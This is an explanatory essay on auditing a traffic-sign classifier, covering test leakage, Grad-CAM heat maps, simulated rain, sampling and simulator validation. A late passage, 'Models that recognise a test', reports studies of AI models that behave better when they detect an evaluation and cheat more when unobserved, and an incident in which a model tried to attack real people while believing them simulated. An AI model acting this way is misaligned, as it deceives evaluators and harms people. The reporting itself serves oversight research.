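| File lists and training log as well | No known sign is in more than one set | Copies under other names |
| Pictures as well | Few or no near-copies are in different sets | What the engineers knew about the test pictures |

The quantitative checks for Req. 7 require different levels of access to the classifier. For the rain test, the auditor only has to feed it pictures and record its answers, while the PGD attack also requires access to the network's internal parameters. Neither test requires the training data, but the check for Req. 30 does, and a supplier may regard that data as its most valuable secret.

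As a compromise, the supplier could run the auditor's comparison program on its own computers and return only the results. The auditor would then need to check that the supplier had included all the training pictures, for instance by comparing their number and fingerprints with the training log.

### Comparing the two kinds of check

A quantitative check can establish how the component behaves in the tested conditions, but not whether the test was fair, because a classifier that has memorised the test pictures can score 99%, just like one that has learned to read signs. An evidence-based check can establish how the developers obtained that score. It does not measure how well the component works, since developers can keep their datasets separate and still train a bad classifier.

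Regulatory proposals generally include both documentation checks and tests of behaviour. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts checks into controls, such as documentation and procedures, and tests of behaviour, and describes them as complementary. *Evidence To Be Provided on the development process*, from the French project PRISSMA on AI in vehicles, requires documentation from the manufacturer in addition to performance tests.

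A list can include both and still miss the right questions. Buscemi and colleagues list nine checks under privacy and data governance, eight of them controls. They include logging every change to the data and recording dataset versions, which would help an auditor of Req. 30, but none of the nine is about keeping test data separate from training data.

A quantitative check can rest on an unsuitable metric, threshold or set of pictures. It can also give the wrong verdict by chance, but the auditor can calculate that risk. An evidence-based check can go wrong because the documents are out of date, the auditor overlooks a line of code, or a company presents a plan as if it had carried it out. The auditor cannot calculate the probability of these errors or predictably reduce it by examining more documents.

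Two auditors who run the same rain pictures through the same classifier should both count 2,031 correct answers out of 2,580, the figure on von Twickel's slides. They may disagree about the parameters beforehand, but once they have settled those, they can calculate the verdict. With Req. 30, they could read the same file and reach opposite verdicts, because one accepts disjoint sets and the other looks for tracks. Lam and colleagues warn that AI auditors have few common procedures and mostly learn on the job, so quality may vary. Companies can shop around for a lenient auditor with either kind of check, but this is harder to spot when an auditor reads documents leniently than when a published threshold is lenient.

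The verdict on Req. 30 also affects how far the verdict on Req. 7 can be trusted. Leakage usually raises a test score, so a fail on Req. 30 casts doubt on a pass for Req. 7, but not on a fail. If some of the rain pictures had near-copies in the training data, the classifier's real accuracy in that simulated rain would probably be below 79%, and it would still fail Req. 7. An auditor should therefore check Req. 30 before spending money on tests whose results may be worthless.

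### Measuring part of Req. 30

An auditor can replace some of the reading with measurement. The simplest method is to compare track numbers. In the benchmark's training data, each file name gives the track number and then the picture's position in the track, according to a copy of the data's description on a BYU-Idaho course page. Track numbers identify a sign only within one class, so the auditor has to combine them with the class. Otherwise, track 5 of the stop signs would seem to match track 5 of the 60 km/h signs. The data pass if no combination of class and track appears in more than one set. A short program can check this in seconds, and every auditor would get the same answer.

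This does not work for the official test pictures, which have no track numbers. Stallkamp and colleagues removed the numbers so that participants in their competition could not infer the class of one picture from others of the same sign. An auditor has to either trust their account of the split or compare the pictures directly.

Perceptual hashing is a common way to compare images. It reduces each image to a short code so that similar images get similar codes. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes using it to find leaks between training and test data in driving datasets. The auditor sets a tolerance, such as a difference of at most 6 out of 64 bits, and the program lists all pairs of images within it.

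Traffic signs are a difficult case for automated duplicate detection. Two different stop signs photographed from the front can look almost identical, while the same sign can look very different from far away and close up. Comparing each of about 39,200 training pictures with each of 12,630 test pictures gives almost 500 million pairs. Even if the program wrongly flagged only one pair in a million, someone would have to check about 500 pairs by eye. Whitton (2025), in a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, found that none of the measures compared could identify duplicates and near-duplicates with full accuracy.

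The auditor can choose the tolerance by testing it on pictures with known answers. Adimoolam built a set of 10,000 pictures with known duplicates to compare two kinds of hash. For traffic signs, the auditor could use the existing training tracks, raising the tolerance until the program found 95% of neighbouring pictures from the same track, and then report that figure along with the share of false alarms. A search with this tolerance would almost certainly expose a random split, because such a split would produce thousands of near-copies. The search could easily miss a single duplicate, but one duplicate would hardly change the score.

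If the search finds copies, the auditor needs to know how much they affect the test score. One option is to calculate accuracy separately for test pictures with and without a near-copy in the training data, as Adimoolam did. This comparison is imperfect because the pictures with copies may also be easier to read. Another option is to remove the copies and test again. For one of its collections of licence-plate pictures, *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) removes the copies from the test set and leaves the training set unchanged, so a smaller training set cannot explain any drop in the score.

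Someone still has to use judgement to choose the unit of separation and the tolerance, and to decide whether a flagged pair shows one sign or two. Similar pictures of two different stop signs are not a leak, because a car will also encounter stop signs that resemble those in the training data. Comparing files cannot reveal whether an engineer looked through the test pictures before the last round of training, so the auditor still depends on access records and interviews for that.

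## Checks that mix measurement and judgement: explaining the model's decisions

A classifier can score well on independent test data and still rely on the wrong features, such as the trees behind a sign. Req. 33, on explaining the network's decisions, is meant to catch this.

Alagarswamy and colleagues had to set two parameters, a method for explaining decisions and a system model. The system model was their one-sentence expectation about the sign's figure, colours "and/or" shape.

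The "and/or" makes the description easy to satisfy. The German signs for 60 and 80 km/h have the same shape and colours and differ only in the number. A classifier that ignored the number could not tell them apart, but it would still match the description. A stricter system model would state which features must matter for each group of signs.

### How Grad-CAM produces a heat map

The team chose Grad-CAM as the explanation method, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced for image networks. It colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to the score for a particular class.

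The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the audited network, produces 512 small grids called feature maps. Each one records where in the picture the network detected a certain pattern. With the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, a feature map has 7 by 7 cells. For a picture of a stop sign, Grad-CAM then works as follows:

1. Run the picture through the network and record the feature maps, *A*ₖ, and the score for "stop", *y*.
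2. For every cell, calculate the gradient, which is how quickly the score would change if the value in that cell increased slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get a single weight for it: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), where *Z* is the number of cells.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them all up, and replace negative values with zero: L = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the picture and colour it, with red for the highest values.

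The heat map is coarse because each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a heat map can locate a cat without making clear why the network predicted "tiger cat". On a speed limit sign, the map could highlight the number without showing which part of the digits mattered.

The information may also come from outside the highlighted spot. In ResNet-18, each cell of the last layer can draw on an area 435 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole picture, although pixels near the cell usually count most.

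### The test and the verdict

Alagarswamy and colleagues produced heat maps for 60 random pictures from each of the 43 classes, or 2,580 in total. In the examples they published, the most important region was the centre of the picture. They analysed all the other heat maps, found similar results, and passed the classifier.

Req. 33 is partly a quantitative check, but the published audit gives no measured value or threshold for it. The team based its verdict on what it saw in the heat maps.

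A highlight at the centre of a heat map is weak evidence because the pictures are cropped around the sign, which is nearly always in the middle and fills much of the frame. If a round sign spans 80% of the picture's width, it covers about half the area (π/4 · 0.8² ≈ 0.50), so a randomly placed highlight would land on it about half the time. The figure, the colours and the shape are all on the sign, so a central highlight cannot show which of them the network used, and a classifier that confused 60 with 80 could produce the same heat maps.

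TÜV AUSTRIA lists this as a typical mistake. Schweighofer and colleagues go further and write that they know of no current method that can establish that a model uses the correct features. If they are right, no set of heat maps could have justified the pass.

### Whether heat maps show what a network has learned

In 2018, researchers began to test systematically whether heat maps depend on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn. A useful heat map should change substantially in both cases.

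Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, another popular method, failed. Its heat maps looked plausible but resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no training. Adebayo and colleagues warned against relying on visual inspection alone.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that these results depend on the task and data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. Recent experiments still support Grad-CAM on this point. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, Grad-CAM's heat maps became almost uniform after the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compared several related methods and found that Eigen-CAM's heat maps did not change (a correlation of 1.000) when the network could no longer classify anything. Most gradient-based methods, which include Grad-CAM,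 changed much more.

Passing such a test is only a minimum, because a heat map can depend on what the network learned and still misrepresent it. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a more direct method, which covers one patch of the picture at a time and measures how much the score changes. Over 2,510 pictures, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is low, though higher than for the older methods they tested.

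Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use the bottom 24% of a picture. They showed it pictures with one animal in the usable part and another in the unusable part. About 22% of Grad-CAM's heat map, measured by strength, fell on the unusable part.

This fault probably does not affect the sign classifier. It arises because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, even if later layers use only some of its cells. ResNet-18 averages each feature map before its final layer, so all the cells in a map have the same gradient and the averaging in step 3 loses nothing.

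Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment for Req. 33 in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. They generated pictures of 82 kinds of German sign, including all 43 from the benchmark. In some training sets, each sign appeared in its typical surroundings, such as the countryside for a wildlife warning. In others, the surroundings were random and therefore unrelated to the class. The table shows the results for signs seen from the front.

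| Network | Training backgrounds | Share of Grad-CAM heat map on the sign | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 92% | 99.77% |
| ResNet-50 | Typical | 90% | 99.74% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Random | 82% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Typical | 69% | 99.75% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Random | 55% | 99.83% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Typical | 59% | 99.80% |

An auditor who judged these networks by their heat maps would have preferred ResNet-50 and might have failed ConvNeXt-Small, which was slightly more accurate. Training ConvNeXt-Tiny on typical backgrounds reduced the share of its heat map on the sign by 13 percentage points, but lowered its accuracy on images with random backgrounds by only 0.05 points.

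Some attention to the background can also be legitimate. Using a different explanation method, Sielemann and colleagues found that networks trained on signs of only one shape relied less on the background. The researchers suggest that a network has to compare a sign with its surroundings to recognise the sign's outline. The German team's system model explicitly allows decisions based on shape, so a highlight just outside the sign would not necessarily contradict it.

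Heat maps that fit the object better are not necessarily more accurate explanations either. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) examined a training method that made heat maps of brain scans overlap better with the tumours. When the researchers tested how well the maps identified the pixels that affected the score, one measure improved, another got worse and a third stayed the same.

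### What heat maps can still reveal

Heat maps are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. Heat maps made with Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training data, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

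Schweighofer and colleagues recommend using explanation methods to look for incorrect features, such as watermarks, and for evidence of data leakage. If all pictures of one kind of sign came from a camera that printed the date in a corner, a heat map might show within minutes that the model was relying on the date.

A heat map might also miss a hidden trigger. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to identify cars by a white square in the corner of the picture. Grad-CAM's highest value was on that corner in every picture with the square and in 92% of those without it. But in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, and nothing in the heat map pointed to the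 missing patch. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger, such as the yellow sticky note in BSI's example of a poisoning attack, could therefore find nothing suspicious in the heat maps of pictures without the trigger.

A strange heat map is therefore a good reason to investigate a component, but a normal one does little to justify passing it. The sign classifier's cut-outs contain so little background that many faults would have been hard to see in a heat map.

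### Changing the picture and counting the answers

An auditor can test what a decision depends on more directly by changing one feature and checking whether the answer changes. Alagarswamy and colleagues mention that automatic tests could detect whether a model uses a certain amount of background information, but they did not run one. For traffic signs, a test could include these changes:

| Change | Correct response | What a wrong response suggests |
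|---|---|---|
| Replace everything outside the sign | Same answer as before | The surroundings influence the decision |
| Turn the 60 on a speed limit sign into an 80 | "80" | Something other than the number decides |
| Cover the sign and leave the surroundings | No better than guessing | The surroundings give away the class |

*Noise or Signal* (2020) is a template for the first change. The researchers placed objects on backgrounds from pictures of the same class and on backgrounds from random classes, and called the difference in accuracy the "BG-gap". Counting changed answers would be better for an audit, because the gap is zero if the new backgrounds correct as many errors as they cause.

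To replace a sign's background, the auditor needs the sign's outline. The German benchmark supplies only a box around the sign, but *MorphoSHAP* (2026) notes that the law standardises the shapes, so a program could fit a circle or triangle inside the box. The synthetic dataset in *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) also supplies outlines, as a mask for each of its 105,500 pictures of 211 kinds of sign.

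Editing an image can change a network's answer, so the test needs a control. The auditor could cut out each sign and paste it onto the background of another image from the same class. If 5% of answers change with unrelated backgrounds and 4% change in the control, most of the effect probably comes from the editing.

The auditor has to set the threshold before the test. Suppose the auditor requires that fewer than 1% of answers change when the background changes. To pass with 2,580 independent pictures and a significance level of 5%, the classifier could change its answer on at most 17 of them. Showing that the classifier follows the altered numbers more than 99% of the time would take 299 pictures without an error.

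The third change is harder to interpret. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tested 32 networks and found that the more powerful ones were better both at predicting from the background alone and at giving the right answer when the background was removed or replaced. A network may therefore be able to use the background without depending on it. This is mostly harmless when the sign is easy to read, but the background could change the decision when the sign is hard to read. The auditor should therefore repeat the background test on images with rain, where this classifier already makes many mistakes. The auditor should also cover the sign with a plain rectangle, because a triangular cover would reveal the sign's shape.

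### What still needs judgement

These tests would give Req. 33 the measured values and thresholds that the published audit lacks, but someone still has to decide what the component should rely on. Wildlife warning signs usually stand in the countryside, and a human driver may use that as a clue. Whether a classifier should be allowed to do the same depends on how often such signs appear elsewhere and what happens if it misreads them there.

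The auditor also has to judge whether the edited pictures are realistic enough. *MorphoSHAP* found that filling removed areas with black instead of grey lowered a common score for explanations from 0.875 to 0.786, mainly because the black areas made satellite pictures look unnatural. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists other choices that affect such tests, including the size of the changed regions. Backgrounds taken from other road pictures avoid artificial fills, but their lighting may not match the sign's.

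The 1% limit also needs a justification, ideally from the same risk analysis that justifies the threshold for Req. 7. Dangerous changes may again need their own limit.

Finally, a replacement test covers only the features that somebody thought of changing. Heat maps can suggest others to test. If the maps for one kind of sign repeatedly highlight the lower left corner, the auditor can cover that corner and count how many answers change.

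## Whether the test represents real use

The rain test for Req. 7 also used edited pictures. Alagarswamy and colleagues added the rain with the Albumentations filter, although their procedure would also have allowed photographs taken in real heavy rain. The 79% applies to a wet road only if the test pictures are representative of those the classifier will receive in use.

### What the filter adds and what it leaves out

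The filter draws short, slanted grey lines over the picture, blurs it and reduces its brightness to about 70%. The "heavy" setting draws one 30-pixel line for every 600 pixels in the picture.

Because these sizes are in pixels, the same setting produces different rain on small and large pictures. The benchmark's pictures are between about 15 and 250 pixels wide, and developers usually resize them for the network. The filter draws 83 lines on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels but only six on one of 60 by 60, where each line is half as tall as the picture. The blur averages over squares of 7 by 7 pixels, which can merge the digits of a speed limit on a picture that small. Developers who apply the filter before enlarging the pictures therefore run a different test from those who apply it afterwards, although both can report "heavy rain".

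Neither test corresponds to a known amount of rain. A requirement could define heavy rain as more than 10 millimetres an hour, but the filter doesn't use that unit. The lines that represent raindrops may not cause most of the errors. An auditor could check by applying the lines, the blur and the darkening separately. If the blur alone reduced accuracy to 80%, the test would mainly measure how well the classifier handles blurred pictures.

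Real rain also has effects that the filter does not reproduce:

| In real rain | Effect on the pictures | Without it, the test is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Drops sit on the windscreen or lens | Part of the sign is bent or smeared, often in several pictures in a row | Too easy |
| Lorries throw up spray | A grey veil hides the sign | Too easy |
| Headlights reflect off wet surfaces | Glare washes out colours | Too easy |
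| The camera needs a longer exposure in dim light | Signs smear as the car moves | Too easy, although the blur covers some of this |
| The detector works less well | Cut-outs are off-centre, and some signs are missing | Too easy or too hard |
| Falling drops are often faint | Less of the sign is covered than by solid grey lines | Too hard |
| Drivers slow down | The camera takes more pictures of each sign | Too hard, if the assistant combines them |

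The benchmark comes from daytime video, so the test also leaves out rain at night. Most of these gaps make the simulated test easier than real road conditions, but some make it harder. An auditor therefore cannot treat the 79% as a worst case, or assume that accuracy in real rain would be lower.

Schweighofer and colleagues list simulating conditions with filters as a typical mistake, because the network is then never trained or tested on the original conditions. The German team trained its classifier on the benchmark's standard training pictures, unaltered. Those pictures therefore included none of the filter's simulated rain and probably little real rain.

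### How well artificial changes predict real ones

Researchers often use such filters because they can apply them to any labelled dataset with almost no effort. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 artificial changes, each at five strengths, to a large public collection of photographs. The changes include snow, frost and fog, but not rain.

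A year later, Rohan Taori and colleagues examined whether results on artificial changes carry over to natural ones. They tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions, some artificial and others natural, such as new photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind the original dataset. Classifiers that coped better with artificial changes were often no better with natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped with several of the natural changes.

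Hendrycks and another group of colleagues reported a more encouraging result for blur in 2021. They collected about 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with these.

The two findings are compatible because some changes are easier to imitate than others. Averaging neighbouring pixels blurs an image much as an unfocused lens does, but grey lines look little like a wet windscreen. The comparison by Taori and colleagues did not include real rain, so it gives a reason to doubt the filter but cannot be used to estimate how far off the 79% is.

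Another problem with artificial tests is that suppliers who know about them can train for them. A supplier whose classifier has failed the rain test can apply the same filter to the training pictures and try again. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that networks trained on one kind of distortion did better than people on that kind but very poorly on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not prepare a network for another kind of random noise.

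A retrained sign classifier could therefore score 95% with the filter and still misread signs in real rain. The German team's result does not have this problem, because their classifier wasn't trained with the filter. An auditor should ask whether the developers trained with the test's filter. If they did, a pass is weak evidence, and the auditor should switch to real pictures or at least to a different way of simulating rain.

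### How much real rain a test would need

Collecting real pictures may be less work than it seems. The ten hours of video behind the German benchmark yielded about 1,730 physical signs, or 173 an hour. At that rate, two and a half hours of driving in heavy rain would provide 420 different signs, enough to give a classifier with a true accuracy of 94% a 90% chance of passing the statistical test against the 90% threshold. The team would have to wait for suitable weather, drive on varied roads and label the pictures, but a car supplier could manage this.

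Rare signs are much harder to collect. The rarest kinds in the benchmark have only nine physical signs each, so finding 60 of each would take about 67 hours of heavy rain. Instead, the auditor could put up the missing signs on a test track with sprinklers, measure the rainfall in millimetres, and film the signs with the car's own camera through a wet windscreen. The recordings would show real drops, though the background would be less varied than on real roads.

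Filtered pictures are still useful for finding faults early. Developers can use them to see which signs become easy to confuse when details disappear, before any test drives in the rain. But the auditor should base the verdict on Req. 7 on real pictures wherever enough are available.

### Defining where the component will be used

Using real pictures does not make a test representative of every wet road, because pictures taken on motorways near Saarbrücken in October may differ from those taken in Berlin in July. TÜV AUSTRIA therefore requires developers to write a "Stochastic Application Domain Definition". Schweighofer and colleagues divide this definition into three parts, shown in the table for the sign classifier.

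| Part | What it describes | Example for the sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How the data arise | The intended use and the process that produces the inputs | Passenger cars on public roads in Germany, by day and night, in all weather; a detector cuts out the signs |
| Technical conditions | Requirements for the inputs that the developers can control | Camera model, position behind the windscreen, exposure settings, smallest permitted cut-out |
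| Sampling strategy | How to draw independent test cases from this domain | Choose drives at random from a year of recordings, then choose signs at random and take one picture of each |

The first two parts let an informed person decide whether the classifier is meant for a particular picture. A sign photographed in France or a cut-out smaller than the permitted size would be outside the domain. The third part determines how often each kind of picture appears in the test. An operational design domain usually lacks this information. It may list rain, night and motorways as permitted conditions without stating how common each is, so two auditors could test the same classifier on very different mixtures of conditions and both claim to have covered the domain.

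Nessler and colleagues consider it meaningless to call a test dataset "sufficiently representative" unless it was drawn at random, after training, from a well-defined distribution. By this standard, the rain test cannot be called representative, because the team did not define a population of rainy pictures. The standard is hard to meet in full, because nobody can sample the drives German motorists will make next year, and even a random sample of last year's drives would miss new signs and roads. But a written definition at least lets readers see where a sample departs from the intended use. Readers may also interpret the definition differently, which raises the question of whose interpretation counts.

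Developers can also narrow the domain instead of extending the test. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, describe a trial with a driverless shuttle in the French project PRISSMA. The shuttle's domain excluded roundabouts, U-turns and merging from ramps because the test track had none of them. This is sound as long as the shuttle never encounters these situations in service.

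The supplier of the sign classifier could likewise exclude heavy rain, and Req. 7 would then need a different worst case. The car would have to detect heavy rain reliably and switch off the display, which would need its own test. Otherwise, drivers would keep using the assistant in heavy rain despite the restriction.

### What the 79% averages over

How the test data are sampled also affects what an accuracy figure means. In Schweighofer and colleagues' example of painted metal parts, 80% of which are blue, a system that fails on every red part can reach 80% accuracy on a random sample but not on one with equal numbers of both colours. However, equal numbers do not always make a test stricter. A system that is 100% accurate on red parts but only 75% accurate on blue ones scores 0.5 · 75% + 0.5 · 100% = 87.5% on the equal sample and 0.8 · 75% + 0.2 · 100% = 80% on the random one. With a threshold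 of 85%, it would pass on the equal sample even though it misjudges a fifth of the factory's output.

The rain test probably used 60 pictures of each kind of sign, as the heat-map test did. If so, the 79% is an average that gives each of the 43 kinds equal weight, not the share of signs that a driver would see displayed correctly in the rain.

The difference could be large. Eight of the 43 kinds are speed limits, so they make up 19% of a test that weights every kind equally. Suppose they make up half the signs a driver passes. The table shows three classifiers that would all score 79% on the test.

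| Accuracy on speed limits | Accuracy on other signs | Accuracy on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 90% | 76.5% | 83% |
| 100% | 74% | 87% |

All three classifiers would still fail if the threshold were 90%. But if speed limits made up 70% of the signs on the road, the last classifier would reach 92% there and pass. The published fail therefore applies when every kind of sign counts equally. Whether it would hold if each kind were weighted by how often it appears on the road depends on figures that the team did not publish.

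Equal weights are defensible for a safety requirement because they keep good results on common signs from hiding poor results on rare signs, which can be important. But they are also arbitrary. They give a wildlife warning as much weight as a stop sign, so they cannot replace separate limits for dangerous mistakes.

Publishing the accuracy for each kind of sign would let readers apply their own weights, though the reweighted results could be somewhat less precise. If speed-limit signs counted for half the total, the margin of error for the rain test would grow from about 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points, because half the result would depend on only 480 pictures.

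Schweighofer and colleagues name four common sampling strategies. For signs in the rain, they would work as follows:

| Strategy | How the auditor chooses pictures | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | At random from all signs recorded in heavy rain | The result estimates accuracy on the road, but rare signs hardly appear |
| Stratified sampling | A fixed number of each kind of sign | Every kind gets its own estimate, but the overall figure needs weights |
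| Cluster sampling | A few drives at random, with every sign in them | Collection is cheap, but signs from one drive share weather and camera |
| Multistage sampling | Many drives at random, then a few signs from each | The pictures are more varied, but the auditor needs access to more drives |

Nessler and colleagues accept that testers may draw difficult cases more often than they occur, or use some synthetic ones, if precise mathematical arguments support this for the particular application. The auditor can correct for extra difficult cases by weighting the results. If the auditor tests stop signs ten times as often as they occur, each stop-sign result counts for a tenth as much in the overall figure. Weighting cannot correct for the difference between synthetic rain drawn as grey lines and real drops on a windscreen, so the auditor needs evidence that the classifier behaves the same way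 with both.

### How vehicle regulations assess a simulator

Carmakers face the same problem on a larger scale when they test in simulators. A driving simulator can produce thousands of dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, and some research systems, such as the SMIRK emergency brake, have run only in simulators. An authority that accepts such results has to know how far they apply to a real car.

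UN Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that continuously help the driver to steer and control speed. According to UNECE's *UN-Regelung Nr. 171* (2024), the German edition, it entered into force on 22 September 2024. Approval combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in use. The regulation would not apply to an assistant that only displays signs, but its Annex 5, published in English by the legal database EUR-Lex, is a useful model for assessing simulated tests. It recommends roughly these steps:

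1. The manufacturer describes what the simulator is for, which assumptions it makes and where its limits are. The manufacturer also justifies how much the simulated results may differ from real ones.
2. The manufacturer rates how much the simulated results influence the system and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Less critical models may not need a full assessment.
3. Verification checks whether the software correctly carries out its designers' model. It includes a sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs slightly to find those with the greatest effect on the results.
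4. Validation checks whether the model resembles the real world. The manufacturer compares simulated and physical tests on measures such as the detection rate. This can cover the weather, camera and vehicle models separately or together.
5. The manufacturer estimates the remaining uncertainty and adds a safety margin.

The manufacturer puts the evidence into a "simulation handbook". The assessor audits it and may run tests. If the simulated results do not match the physical ones well enough, the assessor can ask for either kind of test to be repeated.

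Verification of the rain filter would confirm that it draws the intended 83 lines on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The sensitivity analysis would probably reveal the effect of picture size. Neither would show whether the lines resemble rain. For validation, the auditor would photograph the same signs in dry weather and in heavy rain, apply the filter to the dry pictures, and compare the classifier's accuracy in simulated and real rain. If the simulated accuracy could be up to four percentage points too high, the classifier would need 94% with the filter to support a claim of 90% in real rain.

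The auditor should also compare the results for each kind of sign, because the averages could match even if the errors differ. For example, the classifier could score 79% in both kinds of rain but confuse speed limit signs in one and warning signs in the other.

Such a validation needs many real pictures. Measuring the difference between two accuracies of about 79% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,400 independent pictures in each set. At the benchmark's rate of 173 signs an hour, collecting that many real pictures would take eight hours of heavy rain. Using the same signs in both sets may reduce the number, but an auditor with 1,400 real pictures could test the classifier on them directly and measure its accuracy to within about two points.

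Validating the filter is therefore worthwhile only if auditors use it many times. But a filter that is valid for one classifier may not be valid for another, because one network might be sensitive to the grey lines and another to the blur. Whoever maintains a shared rain simulation would have to validate it with several different networks, and again as designs change.

Annex 5 lets the manufacturer decide how closely simulated and real results must agree, and requires only that it justify the choice. The 90% threshold for Req. 7 poses the same problem, and the same precaution helps here. The manufacturer should set the tolerance before comparing the results.

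The EU regulates fully automated vehicles separately, under Regulation 2022/1426. Its preamble calls for criteria to assess results from "virtual toolchains", meaning the combined software for a simulation. Régnier and colleagues point out that none of the regulation's performance requirements for automated driving systems mentions a possible AI component.

A simulation of brakes only has to reproduce a few physical quantities, such as speed and stopping distance. But a neural network that processes camera images can respond to details that people barely notice, as adversarial attacks show, so a simulated street that looks convincing to an engineer may still change the network's outputs. For a learned component, the auditor should judge a simulator by whether the component behaves the same way in simulation as in the real world, and give little weight to how realistic the images look.

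Cars in use can eventually reveal what the tests missed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* records that the UN's World Forum has since adopted an annex to Regulation 171 on how approval authorities can exchange information about incidents. Incident reports may be the only evidence for conditions that are rare or that nobody thought to simulate, but they arrive after the car has been approved and sold.

### Models that recognise a test

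The sign classifier responds to a given picture in the same way whether it comes from an auditor or from a car on the road. Auditors of general-purpose AI models cannot rely on this, because some of these models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. In results that peralice calls very tentative, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts with the line and 34% without it, while the rate for its predecessor hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. It criticises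 the company for giving little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use for these models than for the sign classifier. Closer monitoring after release could compensate for some of this, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Harmful behaviour in a test is still important evidence, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat it as such even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The study examined an incident in which a model tried to attack real people outside its test, and found that in replications the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were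 simulated.

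## Who decides: domain experts, auditors and authorities

Some decisions in an audit are partly a matter of judgement, such as whether filtered pictures can stand in for real rain. Alagarswamy and colleagues made these decisions themselves for their demonstration. The table shows who would make them in a real audit of Req. 7 under their procedure.

| Decision | In the demonstration | In a real audit |
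|---|---|---|
| Metric and threshold | Accuracy above 90% | Domain experts justify the choice and, "if necessary", make it |
| Severity of the condition | The filter's heavy-rain setting | Domain experts assess the strength and structure of the drops |
| Whether the test is representative | Left open | Domain experts |
| Verdict | Fail | Not specified |
| Release | Not covered | Outside the procedure |

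The procedure does not cover how to choose the experts, what they must record or what happens when they disagree. These are serious gaps, because no single expert is likely to know everything the audit needs. An engineer who designs windscreen cameras can judge whether the filter's grey lines resemble raindrops, but may know little about how drivers react to a wrong speed limit. Nessler and colleagues write that people usually mistrust an AI assistant at first and later become overconfident. If that happens with the sign display, an error rate that is harmless in the first month could be dangerous after a year, and a traffic psychologist would be more likely to notice this than the camera engineer.

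Domain experts can estimate how many crashes would follow if the display misread one sign in ten during heavy rain, but they have no special authority to decide how many crashes are acceptable. A regulator should set the acceptable risk, and the experts should work out the accuracy threshold needed to stay within it.

Who gives the verdict matters a great deal for Req. 33, where the team judged heat maps by eye, but hardly at all for Req. 7, where the verdict is simple arithmetic once the parameters are fixed. Release also involves the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which in Germany grants the type approval a new model needs before it goes on the road, and the carmaker, which decides whether to sell the car. Whoever wants to sell the car has a reason to prefer an easy threshold, so the same person should not make both decisions.

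### Expert sign-off and the average informed user

Under the German procedure, an expert would in effect approve the test as representative. TÜV AUSTRIA's approach, which Simon Schmid and colleagues set out in 2024, instead starts from the written definition of the conditions in which the component will operate. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that readers will interpret even a carefully worded definition slightly differently. For example, "Germany, in all weather" clearly includes rain, but readers may disagree about whether it includes a sign half covered in wet snow.

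TÜV AUSTRIA interprets the domain definition as an "average informed user" would. The idea comes from product liability law, where courts judge labels and instructions by what a hypothetical average consumer would expect. Test data are then representative if they are an independent random sample from the domain as this user would understand it.

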